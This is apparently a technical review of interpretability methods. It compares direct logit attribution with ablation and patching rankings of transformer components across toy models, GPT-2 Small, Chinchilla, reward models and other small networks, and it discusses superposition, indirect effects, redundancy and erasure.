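If only x₁ and x₂ are active, the neuron outputs 1, and removing either one reduces the output to 0. If a third connected feature is also active, the neuron outputs 2. Removing x₁ or x₂ alone then lowers the output by 1, and removing both lowers it by 2. The neuron acts as an AND gate for this pair on one prompt and as an adder on another, depending on whether the third feature, which neither component wrote, is active.

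Superposition could plausibly cause misranking this way, but only if the component reading the features is nonlinear. In these examples, the gate creates a gap of 1, while the overlap shifts a total effect by 0.2. The typical random overlap calculated earlier was only 0.016, so interference would need many active features, or a neuron close to its threshold, to have a comparable influence.

### The nonlinear steps that a projection leaves out

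A transformer has nonlinear steps in its MLP layers, attention patterns and normalisation. Direct logit attribution (DLA) takes the result of each step as given, so it omits earlier components' effects on that result.

The input to an MLP neuron's nonlinear function f can be divided exactly among earlier components, because it is a sum to which component i contributes k·cᵢ, where k is the neuron's vector of input weights. DLA instead starts after f and attributes the whole result to the neuron. It leaves out both the earlier component's contribution k·cᵢ and the response of f, which is close to zero when the neuron is far below its threshold. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth version of the ReLU that maps 1 to 0.84 and 2 to 1.95. If a neuron's input consists of 1 from each of two components, removing one lowers the output by 1.11 and removing both lowers it by 1.95, slightly less than the 2.22 given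 by adding the two individual effects. Many newer models, including the Llama family, multiply two values within each neuron, each computed separately from the residual stream. If one component supplies one factor and a second component supplies the other, removing either component reduces the neuron's output to zero, as in an AND gate.

Attention scores contain a similar product. A head's attention to position j depends on the dot product of a query vector, computed from the stream at the current position, and a key vector, computed from the stream at position j. If A writes part of the query and C writes part of the key, the score contains a term proportional to a·c, which is zero if either is missing. DLA attributes the effect of the moved vector to the head and leaves out the components that made the head attend there. Splitting a head's DLA score by source position does not help, because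 the split also treats the attention weights as fixed.

The softmax then turns scores into weights, and it can behave like an OR gate or an AND gate. Suppose a head chooses between two positions, the second has a score of 0, and two components each add 4 to the score of the first. The first position's weight is 0.9997 with both components, 0.982 with one, and 0.5 with neither. Removing both lowers the weight about 28 times as much as removing one, as expected of an OR gate. A small weight behaves more like an AND gate, because it can need both components to become large. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a small weight α becomes large only after the score changes by about log(1/α), which is 6.9 for a weight of 0.001. One component that adds 3 to the score raises such a weight to only 0.02, but two raise it to 0.29.

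How much this matters in practice depends on how often interventions shift attention. *Whose Effect Is It?* measured the effect of replacing a whole internal state with the state from another prompt, and found that 0.90 of the effect remained when the attention weights were frozen, so most of the effect in those experiments did not depend on shifts in attention. Freezing the weights makes the attention layers linear apart from normalisation, but the MLP layers remain nonlinear, so the result does not imply that the remaining 0.90 was linear.

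Normalisation affects every component at once. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derived the change in a logit when an experimenter alters one component and freezes everything after it except the final scale. If the scale goes from S to S′ and the component's direct effect changes by ΔDE, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

Suppose the logit is 10 and the experimenter removes a component with a direct effect of 0.5. If this shortens the stream enough to make S/S′ equal to 1.02, the formula gives a logit change of 0.2 − 0.51, or −0.31. The 2% change in scale offsets almost 40% of the loss because it amplifies the whole logit, not only the removed part.

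Each earlier layer also reads a normalised copy of the stream. If a component adds a perpendicular vector of length 5 to a stream of length 10, the total length becomes 11.2, so later layers read everything else at 89% of its former strength. If the added vector is also perpendicular to the output direction, the component has a DLA score of 0, even though it has weakened the rest of the input to every later layer and may have pushed some neurons below their thresholds.

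### Three meanings of "downstream bottleneck"

Descriptions of these effects often refer to a bottleneck later in the network, which can mean a residual stream that is too narrow, a late component that collects many paths, or an output that keeps only one direction. Each leads to different errors in DLA.

In GPT-2 Small, each of the 144 attention heads can write into 64 dimensions of the residual stream, and each of the 36,864 neurons can write along one direction. That is 46,080 dimensions in total, 60 times the stream's 768. Components therefore have to share directions, which adds incidental terms to their direct logit attribution (DLA) scores but does not by itself make DLA disagree with ablation.

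Limited width also makes it useful for the network to erase information it no longer needs. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) defines erasure as a sequence in which one component writes a vector, later components use it, and an erasing component then reads it and writes its negative. The paper identifies an instance in a four-layer model. Suppose the writer adds 1 along w and the eraser responds with −0.9, leaving a score of 0.1. DLA gives the writer 1 and the eraser −0.9. Zeroing the writer lowers the score by only 0.1, since the eraser then has nothing to remove, while zeroing the eraser raises it by 0.9. DLA therefore overstates the writer's effect tenfold but gets the eraser's right. Limited width may explain why a network learned to erase, but DLA misranks the two components because the eraser depends on the writer, and both components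 are linear in this example.

Suppose ten early components write along their own perpendicular directions, and a late component B combines them into a single output of 1 along w. DLA gives B a score of 1, which is correct because nothing follows B, and gives each early component a score of 0. If B averages its inputs, each early component has a total effect of 0.1. If B requires all ten inputs, each has a total effect of 1, and if any one is enough, each has a total effect of 0. DLA therefore underestimates each early component's effect by between 0 and 1, depending on how B combines its inputs.

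The ranking reverses if several late components depend on the same early one. Let three late components each write 1 along w, but only when A has written u. By DLA, A scores 0 and each late component scores 1. By ablation, A has an effect of 3 and each late component has an effect of 1. The rank correlation over these four components is −1, again with no superposition. This pattern should appear wherever an early layer produces information that much of the network uses.

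Reward models score answers according to how much people are likely to prefer them, and their output depends directly on only one direction in the final residual stream. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) writes the reward as w_r·h + b_r, where h is the final residual stream and w_r is a fixed vector. If h has 4,096 dimensions, the 4,095 orthogonal to w_r have no direct influence on the reward. Two components whose outputs have the same projection onto w_r therefore have the same direct effect on the reward, however much they differ otherwise.

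The training loss depends only on what lies along w_r after the final layer, so training doesn't directly push early layers to write evidence there. If an early component writes evidence in directions orthogonal to w_r and later layers turn it towards w_r, DLA gives the early component no credit and the later layers all of it. DLA can also overrate an early component that writes along w_r if later layers correct the result. Language models have many output logits, so a component with no effect on the logit difference between one pair of tokens may still change the logits of others. But an analyst who scores components by a single logit difference also ignores all other directions, and faces the same errors.

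Nadaf projected the residual stream onto w_r after each layer for pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In Skywork, an open reward model with 32 layers, the projected difference reached half its final value at about 90% of the depth on average. In ArmoRM, which combines 19 separate objectives, the averages were between 64% and 78%, with much more variation between pairs. For one pair in Skywork, the last three MLP layers had the largest projections, but the first two MLP layers and the first attention layer had the largest patching effects.

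This fits the account above of early layers that feed many later ones, although one pair is not enough to establish how common this is. Nadaf also reports that the late MLP layers with high projections had almost no patching effect, and suggests that parallel paths compensate for them. That cannot explain the result for the last MLP layer, because no component comes after it to compensate. A mismatch between the two methods' baselines, or a change in the final normalisation, is a more likely explanation there.

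### What each explanation predicts

The OR gate shows one form of redundancy, in which a later component needs only one of its inputs. Another form is a backup that writes only when another component's output is missing. Let M write m along w, with m normally 1, and let a later component K write ReLU(1 − m) along w. DLA gives M a score of 1 and K a score of 0. Removing M has no effect, because K then writes the missing 1. Removing K also has no effect, but removing both reduces the output along w by 1. Unlike in the OR gate, DLA disagrees with single ablations here, and its score for M may be the more informative of the two. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) reported compensation between whole attention layers in language models, though the effect of an ablation alone does not distinguish a backup from an eraser.

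Both soften the loss when an earlier component disappears, but they behave differently in an undisturbed run. An eraser is already pushing against the earlier component, so it has a DLA score of the opposite sign, and removing it alone raises the output. A silent backup has a score near zero, and removing it alone does nothing. Ahmad and colleagues add a test that changes the earlier signal by degrees. They model the later component's contribution as

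contribution = own + γλ

where λ is the strength of the earlier signal, with 1 for the undisturbed run and −1 for a full swap to the opposite case. A negative γ means that the later component opposes the signal in proportion to its strength. A backup that switches on at some level would instead show a flat line followed by a rise, and most of the responses they measured were close to straight. The straightness is not decisive on its own, since K above also follows a straight line as m falls from 1 to 0. Its contribution in the undisturbed run is what identifies it as a backup.

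Testing components jointly costs more. Ablating each head and MLP layer of GPT-2 Small singly takes 156 altered runs per prompt, while all pairs take 12,090, and a gate with three redundant inputs would escape even those. With matched baselines, a fixed normalisation scale, and only one cause at work, the predictions are:

| Cause | DLA | Single patch or ablation | Joint patch or ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
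| Superposition: overlap with the output direction | Extra terms of either sign, largest for components with long outputs | Shifts by the same amount as DLA | Equals the sum of the single effects |
| Superposition: interference at a later component's input | No term for the component that interferes | Usually small, and dependent on which other features are active | Close to the sum, except near a threshold |
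| Indirect effects | Early component near zero; the late component that uses it gets the credit | Early component large, sometimes larger than any late one | For two early inputs: the sum if the reader is linear, less if it needs both |
| Redundancy: either input is enough | Both inputs near zero | Both near zero | Large, far above the sum |
| Redundancy: silent backup | Main component high, backup near zero | Both near zero | Large, far above the sum |
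| Erasure | Writer high, eraser of opposite sign | Writer near zero; removing the eraser restores what it had removed | About the same as removing the writer alone |

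## Experiments in small models where the answer can be checked

In a large language model, several of these causes may act together, and there is no list of correct answers to check a ranking against. Small networks are easier to check because an experimenter can choose the function the network has to learn, or remove each part in turn and measure the damage. None of the experiments below compares a ranking of components by DLA with a ranking by ablation, so each tests only one part of the argument.

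### Unwanted weights between features

Superposition affects the connections between features as well as the features themselves. Suppose one layer writes feature j along a direction dⱼ and a later layer reads feature i along a direction rᵢ. The strength of the connection is rᵢ·dⱼ, which researchers call a virtual weight because the model never stores it as a separate number. If rᵢ is the output direction w, the virtual weight is the overlap w·dⱼ that enters a DLA score. The incidental terms in the score come from virtual weights that serve no purpose.

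Olah and colleagues call these interference weights. They study them in the toy model x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b), with 100 features in 20 dimensions and each feature active 2% of the time, and treat U = WᵀW as a table of 10,000 virtual weights. The network has to copy each feature to itself, so U should ideally have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. That is impossible, because U has at most 20 nonzero eigenvalues. If every diagonal entry is 1, the eigenvalues add up to 100, so their squares add up to at least 20 × 5² = 500. The squared entries of U have the same sum as the squared eigenvalues. The diagonal contributes only 100, so the squares of the other 9,900 entries add up to at least 400, and their root-mean-square size is at least 0.2.

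In the toy model, the experimenter knows the true features, because each row and column of U belongs to one of them, but U still contains the unwanted entries. So even a tool that recovered every feature of a language model without error would leave the model's interference weights in place.

To find out which weights matter, Olah and colleagues set one weight at a time to zero and measured how much the loss rose (ΔL). They counted a weight as real if ΔL exceeded 0.0001. They also trained a second network from a different random start. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

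In this first network the real weights are also the largest. Olah and colleagues then built a harder case, because in an earlier language model the intended and unintended weights of one feature had overlapped in size. The harder network has to compute y = ReLU(Ax + v) for 128 features through 16 dimensions. A is a fixed random matrix in which only about 200 of the 16,384 entries are nonzero, and v is −0.1 throughout. Here real and interfering weights overlap, so no cut-off on size separates them. (Olah and colleagues ask readers to treat all of this as preliminary.)

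One could instead try to split the weights into intended and interfering parts. Parameter decomposition methods write a network's weights as a sum of components that each do one job, but Shi and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether these methods can isolate a known interference component. Olah and colleagues doubt that the weights are always a sum of such parts. For example, a network that stores two features in opposite directions of a single dimension can double both with one weight of 2, but giving each feature its own component of 2 would produce a total weight of 4.

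### Which scores find the weights that matter

Measuring ΔL requires evaluating the loss separately for each weight. That is feasible for 16,384 weights, but some current tools extract tens of millions of features, and the number of virtual weights grows with the square of the number of features. Olah and colleagues therefore tried four scores that take less computation. In the formulas, xⱼ is the input feature, ŷᵢ is the network's output, E is an average over inputs, and 1(…) is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

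| Score | Formula | Gives a high score to |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Uᵢⱼ | Large weights |
| Expected attribution | E[1(ŷᵢ > 0)·xⱼ]·Uᵢⱼ | Weights that contribute a lot while their output is active |
| Target-weighted attribution | (E[ŷᵢ·xⱼ]/E[ŷᵢ])·Uᵢⱼ | The same, with more weight on large outputs |
| Coactivation | E[1(xⱼ > 0)·1(ŷᵢ > 0)] | Pairs that are often active together |

The scores looked much better when Olah and colleagues measured how much of the total loss effect they recovered instead of how many real weights, because real weights differ widely in importance.

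In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on the harder network. They froze the matrix that compresses the inputs because this reproduced the original patterns most consistently. Unlike in the original, training therefore could not rearrange the input directions to reduce interference.

They added two methods that use the loss directly. Expected Gradients multiplies each weight by the gradient of the loss, averaged over random points between the weight's removal and its full value. Their own method, Matryoshka Attribution (MAttr), learns a score for every weight. At each training step it draws a random number k, turns the scores into multipliers between 0 and 1 that add up to k, applies them to the weights, and adjusts the scores to lower the resulting loss. Because k keeps changing, the scores form a single ordering that has to work for both small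 and large selections.

Both methods clearly outperformed the four earlier scores. They did almost as well as a ranking by ΔL itself when measured against single-weight ΔL. Expected Gradients did best at recovering the known nonzero entries of A. The most relevant result here is that both methods outperformed expected attribution, which is the earlier score closest to an averaged DLA score. Both scores multiply a feature's strength by its virtual weight.

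Arora and colleagues also object to ΔL as the ground truth because it removes one weight at a time and so misses joint effects, as single ablations do at an OR gate. They therefore zeroed all but the top k weights in each ranking and measured the loss as k varied. One version of MAttr did best. With some of the weights removed by its ranking, the network reached a lower loss than the full network, which suggests that the interference weights together increase the loss. This comparison favours MAttr, which trains on nearly the same objective. The simpler method did better at recovering A, a test that doesn't share that bias.

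The type of removal also matters. *FlyHack* (2026) tested each connection in a small visual model whose wiring follows a connectome, a map of the connections between real neurons. Gradient-based scores ranked the important connections highly whichever replacement value they assumed, but their sizes were meaningful only for the intervention they were designed to match.

These toy networks isolate interference well because only a ReLU separates a virtual weight from the output. They have no later layers to create indirect effects or erase anything, so they cannot show how much interference adds to the gap between direct and total effects in a deep model.

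Arora and colleagues also applied MAttr to GPT-2 Small, on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. MAttr gave a high score to one head in Wang and colleagues' published circuit, while single interventions and Expected Gradients ranked it among the lowest. This pattern would appear if other heads could take over when that head was disabled, but Arora and colleagues did not test that explanation.

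### The same weights in a trained language model

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for interference in a one-layer transformer trained on ordinary text and code, with 2.9 million parameters and a 256-dimensional residual stream. The model has no normalisation step, so its logits split exactly into contributions without the need to hold σ fixed. Turner and colleagues replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder, a network trained to imitate the layer's output using 4,096 sparse features, and kept the transcoder's error as a separate term. They then wrote out every connection between tokens, positions, features and logits, about 331 million virtual weights.

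One example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE in capitals. After reading as far as "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". The logits are the sum of contributions from a direct path from the current token, a path through attention, and a path through the MLP layer. The top token is " Mrs" for the direct path, "ely" for the attention path, and "ATION" for the MLP path. "E" has the highest total because all three paths score it fairly highly. An analyst who judged each path by its top token would therefore name three wrong answers, even though the projections are exact and their sum gives the correct prediction.

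Among the direct weights from "IN" to the vocabulary, the largest points to "utions", which never follows "IN" anywhere in the training data. To see how much such a weight matters, Turner and colleagues estimate its effect on the output probabilities. For a weight v (written w in their formula) that leads from a source of strength s to a token with probability p, the estimate is

effectiveness = ½ · v² · E[s² · p(1 − p)]

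A weight that adds 2 to the logit of a one-in-a-million token scores 0.000002 when its source is active. A weight that adds 0.5 to the logit of a token with probability 0.3 scores 0.026, about 13,000 times as much. By this measure, the "utions" weight scores roughly a thousandth as much as the most effective weights from "IN".

Effectiveness does not measure whether a weight improves the prediction, so Turner and colleagues also measured the average change in loss when they removed a weight. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, those in the middle were mixed, and the least effective did almost nothing. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, the total benefit of the helpful ones was about 13 times the total damage from the harmful ones. Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, from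 about 3.4.

This is good evidence that interference exists in a trained transformer and misleads anyone who reads its weights by size. It also suggests that the harm is limited. The "utions" weight is large because the softmax leaves little reason to correct it, and an analyst who projects onto a plausible answer such as "Paris" would mostly avoid such errors. Larger models have more dimensions but also more features to fit into them, so the proportions could differ in either direction. This model also has only one layer, so it has few of the later steps through which interference could change a component's indirect effect.

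### Gradient size against ablation

*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) compares entire components in transformers trained to reverse or sort lists of whole numbers. Each transformer has four layers, each with four heads and an MLP layer, for a total of 20 components, few enough to ablate every one. The lists had three to seven numbers in training and eight to eleven in the test.

Ye ranked the components by the size of the loss gradient with respect to the weights that determine what a component writes, adjusted for the number of weights. Ye also ranked them by how much accuracy dropped when a component's output was replaced with its mean. The rank correlation between the two measures averaged 0.72 over nine networks for reversal and 0.27 over ten networks for sorting. Replacing the output with zero instead gave 0.73 and 0.34, so the choice of baseline does not explain the difference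 between the tasks. Ye emphasizes one sorting network with a correlation of −0.18, but this is weak evidence by itself because with only 20 components, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.23.

The gradient measure describes how sensitive the loss is to small changes in a component's weights. It has no sign and, unlike DLA, is not a projection onto the output. Because it passes through all the later layers, it includes the indirect effects that DLA leaves out, at least for small changes. DLA tends to underrate early components that work through later ones, whereas Ye's gradients overrated heads in the second layer and underrated heads in the last. A low correlation here therefore cannot count as evidence about DLA, though it does show that taking the later layers into account does not guarantee a correct ranking.

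Ye attributes the overrated heads to redundancy. On sorting, removing one of them lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, and removing them jointly lowered it by 43.8. Ye concludes that the joint damage is 14 times what the single removals predict, but that ratio compares removing several heads with removing one. If the heads had independent effects, removing n of them would lower accuracy by n × 3.1 points, and Ye does not state n for this test. The ten networks have 35 overrated heads in total, or 3.5 per network on average. If Ye removed all of them, the expected drop is about 11 points, and the actual drop was about four times that. If Ye removed only two per network, as in a separate pruning test, the actual drop was about seven times the expected one.

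A fourfold excess would still be large, but the excess varies a great deal between networks. In one network, removing a single head lowered accuracy by 9 points on average, and removing the heads together lowered it by 14, which is less than the sum for even two heads. In another, removing single heads slightly improved accuracy, but removing them together reduced it from 73% to zero.

Such an excess can also arise without redundancy, because Ye counts an answer as right only if the whole sequence is correct. Suppose the correct number's logit is 3 higher than the next highest, and each of two heads contributes 2 to that difference. Removing either head reduces the difference to 1 and the answer stays right, but removing both reduces it to −1 and the answer becomes wrong. The heads' effects on the logit difference add exactly, yet each head looks dispensable when measured by accuracy. Measuring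 the joint effect on logits would distinguish this case from an OR gate.

The design gives a complete causal ranking for networks trained from scratch with several random initializations. Ye leaves open whether the pattern holds in pretrained language models. The lists were also longer than any in training, so the results may partly reflect how these networks fail on unfamiliar lengths.

### A readable value that the network does not use

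Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, tested whether a network uses the values that a linear reader can find in its activations, on a task whose intermediate steps are known. Given a number N, a base B and a digit position D, the network must report that digit of N written in base B:

answer = ⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B

With N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the answer is 15. Going by the formula, a network might compute Bᴰ, then the quotient N/Bᴰ, and then the digit. Darade and Thorat trained three ten-layer transformers, which correctly answered an average of 99.83% of held-out questions.

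They first looked for these values with linear probes. Much like a DLA projection, a probe is a weighted sum of an activation's entries, but the experimenter fits the weights to predict a chosen quantity. At D's token position, probes explained essentially all the variance in Bᴰ and 96% of the variance in the quotient. A linear fit to the raw values of N, B and D explained only 25% and 50%, respectively. So far, the evidence seems to favour the step-by-step account.

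However, some of the probes worked nearly as well on untrained networks, which fits Hänni and colleagues' theorem about layers with random weights.

Darade and Thorat then tested what the answer positions read from D's position. They ran the network on one prompt but, in all ten layers, replaced the keys and values that the answer positions read from D's position with those from a second prompt. When the second prompt differed only in N, or only in B, every answer stayed the same. When it differed only in D, 99.84% of the answers switched to the second prompt's answer. If the answer positions had been using the quotient from D's position, a different N should have changed the answers.

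The order of the prompts strengthens the test. D comes last before the answer, and attention only goes backwards, so the answer positions are the only later places that could have read the quotient. The quotient could still have a small influence, since the test counts only changed answers. The network may also compute a quotient of its own at the answer positions, where Darade and Thorat did not trace the calculation.

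N, B and D mostly travel to the answer positions separately and combine there, according to a search for a smaller set of attention connections that preserved most of the accuracy. DLA would probably credit the components that combine the three inputs and give much less credit to the heads that deliver them. Yet those heads are essential, since accuracy fell to 32% when Darade and Thorat blocked all attention from the answer positions to D.

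The experiment distinguishes values that can be read out of the network from values the network uses, but it doesn't establish that the network is in superposition. Few tasks in a large language model come with a formula that lists the candidate intermediate values. Many later positions could usually read any given value too, so swapping what passes along a single route would rule out much less than it does in the small model.

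## Comparisons of projection rankings with patching rankings

Researchers can score the same components of a pretrained model by projection and by patching and see where the two rankings differ, though they have no known formula to check either ranking against. Studies have done this on models ranging from GPT-2 Small to one with 70 billion parameters. Much of the difference between their results comes from what each study counts as patching.

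### The heads that choose between two names

The most closely studied case is the task behind the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", which researchers call indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 Small arrives at "Mary". Their circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, and its main path has three steps:

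1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that the name has already appeared.
2. At the final token, S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) attend to the second "John" and bring this information forward.
3. Name mover heads, also at the final token, use the information in their queries. It makes them attend less to "John" and therefore more to "Mary", and they copy the name they attend to into the output.

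The main name movers are heads 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0, written as layer.head with both counted from zero. The S-inhibition heads are 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10.

| Heads | Where they write | Projection onto "Mary" minus "John" | Main route to the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | Final token | Large | Direct |
| S-inhibition heads | Final token | Near zero | Through the name movers' queries |
| Duplicate-token and induction heads | Second "John" | No term in the sum | Through the S-inhibition heads, then the name movers |

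DLA at the final token therefore identifies the heads in the first row and misses the rest. Patching an S-inhibition head shifts the name movers' attention from "Mary" towards "John", so its total effect is substantial but almost entirely indirect. By contrast, DLA may overstate the effect of removing a name mover, since backup heads make up part of the loss, and a few late heads also lower the correct name's logit.

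Wang and colleagues separated these routes with path patching, a method they introduced. It replaces what one component sends to one chosen receiver and leaves what it sends to all the others unchanged. They held later attention heads fixed but let the change pass through later MLP layers. Their "direct" effects can therefore include effects that work through those MLP layers, which a projection would exclude.

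The S-inhibition heads show how heads in a trained model can interact through the product of query and key. They change the name movers' queries, and so change where the name movers attend. Direct logit attribution (DLA) treats that attention as fixed and attributes the whole result to the name movers. The S-inhibition heads would therefore rank low in DLA even if every feature in the model had its own direction, so their low ranking is not evidence of superposition.

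### Forty-five nodes in Chinchilla

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum et al., 2023) applied both projection and patching scores to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and an MLP, for a total of 5,200 components. Each prompt gave a multiple-choice question with four answers labelled A to D, and ended where the model has to name a letter.

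Lieberum and colleagues projected each component's output onto the correct letter, subtracted its average projection onto all four letters, and averaged the result over 128 prompts. Like a logit difference, this score is zero for a component that raises all four letters equally. Just 45 components, 32 heads and 13 MLP layers, accounted for 80% of the summed positive scores.

They then patched each of the 45 components separately. Using two prompts with different correct letters, they inserted the component's activation from the second prompt into a run on the first and measured how far the second prompt's letter rose relative to the four-letter average. They found that the total effect seemed to track the direct effect "only somewhat".

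The two scores have different baselines, but that difference alone should not make their rankings disagree here. A component's contributions to the four letters, measured from their average, must add up to zero, so a component that adds 3 to the correct letter takes an average of 1 from each of the others. The patch moves the second prompt's letter from "incorrect" to "correct", so the direct part of its effect is 3 − (−1), or 4. If all pairs of letters are equally common and the normalisation scale stays fixed, the same factor of 4/3 applies to every component, and the order does not change.

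In the first of two notable departures, the total effect of head 18 in layer 24 is far above its direct effect. Lieberum and colleagues traced this to later heads that attend to the correct letter and copy it. Head 18 collects information from the text of the correct answer and passes it to the queries of those later heads. It plays much the same role as the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 Small and is misranked for the same reason.

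The second departure is harder to explain. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and the factor of 4/3 makes the shortfall larger. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that later layers may tone down overconfident answers, but they did not test this. Two less interesting possibilities they mention are that mixing activations from two prompts may have side effects and that the projection holds the normalisation scale fixed. The fixed scale seems unlikely to matter much, since they found that patching any one component changed the final scale only slightly.

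Averaging over letters hides further differences. Most of the 13 MLP layers contributed strongly when one or two particular letters were correct, but had little effect or even a harmful one for the others. When Lieberum and colleagues split the total effects by letter, the results were confusing and partly contradicted their other findings. They tentatively attributed this to backup behaviour.

The comparison covers only components with large projections, so it excludes any with a projection of zero and a large total effect. The IOI circuit suggests that there are many of these. But restricting a sample to its highest scorers usually weakens a correlation that holds over the whole range. The loose match among 45 components is therefore weak evidence of how well the two rankings would agree over all 5,200.

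The projection was more useful for finding a set of components than for ranking them. When Lieberum and colleagues patched in all 45 components together, the model recovered most of its accuracy on the second prompt's answer. They describe such a set as a cross-section of the circuit, because earlier computation reaches the output mainly through it. DLA can locate this set because the components that write the answer have to project onto it, but it does not find the earlier components that determine what they write.

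### Negative correlations in two reward models

Nadaf reports a much sharper disagreement in Skywork and ArmoRM, the two reward models described earlier. Each has 32 layers, which gives 64 components, counting each attention layer and each MLP layer as one. For each of three qualities (helpfulness, correctness and safety), Nadaf took one preferred and one rejected answer to the same prompt. A component's projection score is the size of its projection onto the reward direction at the last token. To get its patching score, Nadaf ran the model on the preferred answer, replaced the component's output with its output from the rejected answer, and recorded the size of the change in reward.

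| Quality | Spearman's ρ, Skywork | Spearman's ρ, ArmoRM | p-value, Skywork | p-value, ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 | 0.0002 | 0.024 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 | 0.042 | 0.325 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 | 0.598 | 0.556 |

The mean correlation is −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM. Four of the six correlations are negative, including all three that are significant at the 5% level.

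For Skywork's helpfulness pair, mentioned earlier, late MLP layers had the largest projections and early layers had the largest patching effects. The three largest projections were 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 reward units, and the three largest patching effects were 30.31 (for the first MLP layer), 11.53 and 6.09. For the correctness pair, three attention layers between the tenth and the fifteenth had the largest patching effects, at 13 to 16 units.

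The projection half of this result is well supported. Nadaf computed projections for 200 pairs per quality, and for every quality in both models, the last MLP layer was among the top ten components in at least 192 of those pairs. The patching half is based on only three pairs per model. Computing time is a likely reason, because patching all 64 components took about 30 minutes per pair, compared with 10 seconds for the projections. At that rate, patching 600 pairs would take 300 hours for each model.

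The p-values do not make up for the small number of pairs. Each is calculated as if the 64 components were independent observations, so at best it shows that the two orders are related on that one pair. With six tests, a Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.008, and only the p-value for Skywork's helpfulness pair is below that. ArmoRM's mean is practically zero. On its correctness pair, the Pearson correlation of the sizes is +0.42, while the rank correlation is +0.125, because a few extreme components dominate the Pearson correlation. Nadaf accepts that the separate values are only point estimates, but considers the overall conclusion robust because it holds across six combinations of model and quality.

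### Why that comparison favours early layers

However, all six combinations share a design that could by itself produce a low or negative correlation. The projection is taken only at the last token, while the patch covers every position where the two answers overlap. Patching changes nothing within the prompt, because the prompt is the same in both runs and attention only looks backwards. Patching the first MLP layer alters its output at every overlapping answer token, and that output feeds into 31 later layers. Patching the last MLP layer can affect the reward only through the last token. The projection therefore tends to favour late layers, and the patch early ones. If projections steadily grew with depth and patching effects steadily shrank, ρ would be −1 regardless of what the components computed.

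The two answers can also differ in length. Nadaf's software copies activations position by position and stops where the shorter answer ends. If the rejected answer is shorter, the last token of the preferred answer keeps its original activation. Patching the last MLP layer then has no effect on the reward, even though that layer has the largest projection of any component. This would explain the layer's near-zero patching effect, which compensation by later layers cannot. If the rejected answer is longer, the last token receives an activation from the middle of the rejected answer, which has no counterpart in the projections.

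Copying by position also mismatches words, because the fortieth token of one answer is usually different from the fortieth token of the other. Inserting the first MLP layer's output therefore combines the embedding of one word with the processed form of another throughout the answer. Replacing the whole preferred answer with the rejected one would lower the reward by exactly the gap between them, which averages 6.4 units for Skywork's helpfulness pairs. Patching one MLP layer changed the reward by 30.31 units, almost five times as much. This pair may have had an unusually large gap, but it would have to be extreme for the patch to have removed only what distinguishes the two answers. More probably, the mismatch meant that the patched model was no longer processing coherent text.

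The projections also have smaller problems. Nadaf takes the reward direction from the output layer's weights and leaves the final normalisation out of the projection. Omitting the normalisation's learned gain can change the order within one run because the gain multiplies each dimension by a different number, whereas omitting a common scale would not. For ArmoRM, the direction is a plain average over the model's 19 objectives, although the model weights them differently for each prompt.

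Nadaf's explanation is that the late layers are redundant with one another, while nothing can replace a missing early layer. The explanation does not involve superposition. The claim about early layers concerns their indirect effects, and it is plausible because later layers use an early layer's output. Patching one layer at a time cannot settle the claim about late layers, but patching several late layers together could, provided that the patch reached the last token.

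A fairer test would use answers of equal length that differ in a word or two. It would project the difference between the two runs, patch only the last token, and compare components of similar depth. The correlation might well stay low, since the IOI and Chinchilla results give good reason to expect large indirect effects. But the −0.256 correlation reflects both those effects and the patching method, in unknown proportions.

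### One component at a time against whole sets

*Explaining the Explainer* (van Breda and Acar, 2026) also reports a negative result for DLA. It studies a transformer for symbolic regression, the task of finding a formula that fits a table of numbers. The model's encoder processes the table, and its decoder writes the formula one symbol at a time. Van Breda and Acar looked for the smallest set of encoder components that still lets the model write a given operator, such as sine. They conclude that DLA produces sets that are far too large.

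What they call direct logit attribution is actually a ranking by total effect, not a projection. They replaced one component at a time and ranked the components by how much the operator's logit changed. A projection would not be possible in the encoder, because its output reaches the logits only through the decoder, so no encoder component has its own term in the final sum. Their experiment therefore bears on a different question, which is whether any ranking of single components can identify a set that works together.

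To turn the ranking into a set, van Breda and Acar replaced every encoder component with its average activation, then restored them from the highest score to the lowest. For the sine, restoring the first 50 brought no improvement, and the model needed almost all of its components (about 117) to perform close to normally. Their own method, an evolutionary search that tests whole sets and favours small ones that work, found sets of 52 or 57 components, depending on the criterion for success.

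The 50 components without improvement look worse than they are. If the smallest known sets have more than 50 members, even an ideal order might show little before that point. The telling part is how many more components the single-patch order needed afterwards. (Its exact length depends on a cut-off that van Breda and Acar admit is arbitrary.)

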